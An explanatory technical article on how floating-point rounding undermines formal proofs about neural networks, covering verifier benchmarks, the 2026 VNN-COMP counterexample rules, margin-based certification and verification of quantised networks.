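In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. For x = 15, the device computes 15/16 = 0.9375 exactly. For x = 15.00000286, adding 1 should give 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are spaced about 0.0000019 apart, and the device rounds the sum up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator large enough that the quotient falls to 0.93749994, even though the input rose. The drop is only 0.00000006, but a proof about the deployed network that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would contain a false step.

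Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time for each piece of code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11 per cent of the pieces and an incorrect one for 3 per cent, and reached no verdict for the rest. More than a fifth of the verdicts were therefore wrong. Nearly all of these were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't approve a faulty program. Only PeSCo declared unsafe code safe, which it did in ten cases.

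Functions such as exponentials cause part of the problem, because the C language leaves their exact results to whoever writes the mathematical library. A verifier therefore has to rely on an assumption about what the device will compute. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one such library, two of the tools avoided almost all of their earlier wrong verdicts on code that calls these functions, but they proved hardly anything new.

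Network size is the larger obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42 per cent of the problems about single layers with at most ten inputs, but less than 10 per cent in every category of whole networks. Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC solved the most problems, at 162. In one family of small networks, it completed proofs only when the layers were four neurons wide. Newer versions of ESBMC have not improved steadily. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

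### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

The same gap makes it hard to judge verifiers. In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample even if it broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. They could therefore have had to accept both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it. For example, the two-ReLU network from the section on proofs has a maximum of exactly 2 when its inputs lie between −1 and 1, so "the output never exceeds 2" is true. But an input of x₁ = 1.00005 and x₂ = 0, which breaks the limits by only 0.00005, gives 2.0001.

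For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to satisfy the original limits exactly. They then ran the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output violated the property with no tolerance, the tool that submitted the counterexample received full points, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the submitting tool still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had claimed a proof.

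Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. A verifier finds an input for which it calculates an output of 1.50001, but the reference run gives 1.49999. The verifier may well be right about the exact network, and its developers could not have known how the reference software would round. Under the new rule, the verifier gets its points, and a rival verifier that reports a proof of the property also keeps its points.

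Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference run also involves rounding, so another software version or processor might put the output on the other side of 1.5. Fixing the software makes the verdict repeatable, but they say it cannot provide an "implementation-independent notion of validity" for such borderline cases. For a ReLU network, a judge could get a definite answer by recomputing the output in exact fractions, but that answer would be about the ideal network and might be wrong for every device that runs it.

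Borderline cases seem uncommon among the problems that researchers study. Manino and colleagues translated two older sets of competition networks into C, re-ran the known counterexamples, and confirmed a violation for 206 of 208 properties.

### Proving the property with a margin

The most direct repair is to prove slightly more than is needed. Let g(x) be the exact lead of the correct label, let ĝ(x) be the lead on the device, and suppose a sound rounding bound guarantees that the two never differ by more than e anywhere in the region. If the verifier proves g(x) > e for every x in the region, then

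ĝ(x) ≥ g(x) − e > 0,

and the device gives the correct label too. The standard worst-case bounds hold for any order of addition, so this works even if the order is unknown. In the three-number example, two additions with a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴ each can move the total by about 2. The exact sum of 16,777,218, less this allowance, covers the device's 16,777,216.

The bound has to be proved. Jia and Rinard, like Jin and colleagues, warn against relying on informal margins, such as proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999.

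Murray has built a certifier on this principle. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, calculated from the weights, which limits how much the exact lead can change per unit of distance between two pictures. For a region of radius ε, the lead can fall by at most Lε. The certifier accepts a picture if

ĝ(x) − Lε − e₁ − e₂ > 0,

where e₁ bounds the rounding error at the picture itself and e₂ bounds it everywhere in the region. Both are necessary because the certifier starts from a rounded lead and makes a claim about other rounded leads. Suppose ĝ(x) is 0.50, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3. The lead can fall by 0.36, which leaves 0.14. Rounding bounds of 0.01 each would leave the certificate intact, but bounds of 0.08 each would cancel it.

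The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray's certifier could certify. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured differences to tighten the bounds.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
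| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour pictures) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For most tasks this loss is small, and each check takes a few thousandths of a second on a laptop. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 because its images contain more numbers, which makes the rounding bounds large compared with the change the certificate allows. A network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 percentage points on handwritten characters. The certifier also rejected every false certificate Murray had found earlier, and it certified nothing for the networks with altered weights.

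Other methods that account for rounding verify fewer inputs. ERAN, an older verifier, adds an allowance for rounding throughout its analysis. In its 32-bit setting it verified 90.46 per cent of the digits correctly, but no more than 0.02 per cent of the inputs on four other image tasks.

Murray's certifier certified nothing in 16-bit floating point. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, and multiplying that count by the unit roundoff of 2⁻¹¹ gives a factor of 1.5, so the error bound is larger than the numbers it applies to. Adding in 32 bits should allow much tighter bounds, but Murray leaves that case for later work.

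The method also assumes that the device rounds every operation to the nearest representable number. The resulting bound holds for any reduction order, but not for a kernel that uses different arithmetic, so the Winograd algorithm and Nvidia's tensor cores would each need their own bound. Murray's evaluation covers only networks of fully connected layers and ReLUs.

A rounding margin doesn't cover conversion to INT8 either, because quantisation changes the network itself. A proof about the floating-point version therefore guarantees little about the INT8 version that a small device runs.

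### Verifying integer networks directly

Engineers can instead prove the property for the quantised network. Its integer sums are exact in any order, so the proof doesn't have to specify which kernel the device will use. If the proof also models how the device rounds when it scales the sums back to eight bits, it applies to the numbers the device actually computes.

Jia and Rinard describe a variant that works even on floating-point hardware. Suppose every input to a layer and every weight is a multiple of 1/16. Each exact sum is then a multiple of 1/256, or about 0.0039. If the hardware's total error is always less than half of that, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum. A very loose error bound is therefore enough.

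Integer arithmetic doesn't make verification easier in theory. The translation from 3-SAT used to prove that ordinary verification is NP-hard also works for quantised networks. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with moderate memory but possibly enormous time. Most computer scientists believe its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

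Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that this result has been widely misread as showing that quantisation makes verification harder, when the added difficulty comes from the richer language used to state properties. They also show that if the network's number format is fixed, the problem is NP-complete with either kind of property, as it is for real numbers. The harder result applies when the number of bits is part of the input, as when somebody supplies a network together with an instruction to run it at a certain precision. A developer who ships an INT8 model has already fixed the format, so the NP-complete case applies.

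The 2020 report found that verifiers for quantised networks could handle only much smaller networks than the best verifiers for real arithmetic could. One reason is that rounding turns a smooth line into a staircase. A verifier can enclose the staircase between two straight lines, half a step above and half a step below, but this loosens the bounds at every layer, and removing the slack means splitting the problem into many more cases.

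The proof also holds only on hardware that follows the modelled rules. It would not hold with the older Intel instruction that clips sums to 16 bits, or on a chip that rounds halfway cases differently from those rules.

### Fixing the environment and verifying that

The remaining fix is to hold the order of operations and the number format constant and have the verifier follow them step by step. Szász and colleagues show that such a proof would be practically sound. They think practical soundness will require strong assumptions of this kind, since covering every possible environment would take too much computation.

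The engineer first has to find out the order of addition. Manufacturers often don't publish it, but Yao and colleagues mention tools such as FPRev, which infer it from a system's results. The engineer then has to pin the kernel so that the software can't choose another, which slows down a server. The proof applies only to that configuration, so a library update that changes the order of a single sum invalidates it, even if no test shows a difference.

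Verifiers would need to change as well. None of those Szász and colleagues tested accepts a description of the device's order as input, and their paper does not give a design for one that does.

Microcontrollers are the easiest place to start because the C code that tools such as ACETONE generate shows the order of every addition, and a verified compiler can preserve that order in the machine code. Manino and colleagues generated their benchmark networks with two similar tools. Their results suggest that what is still missing is a verifier that can analyse such code for more than a few neurons.
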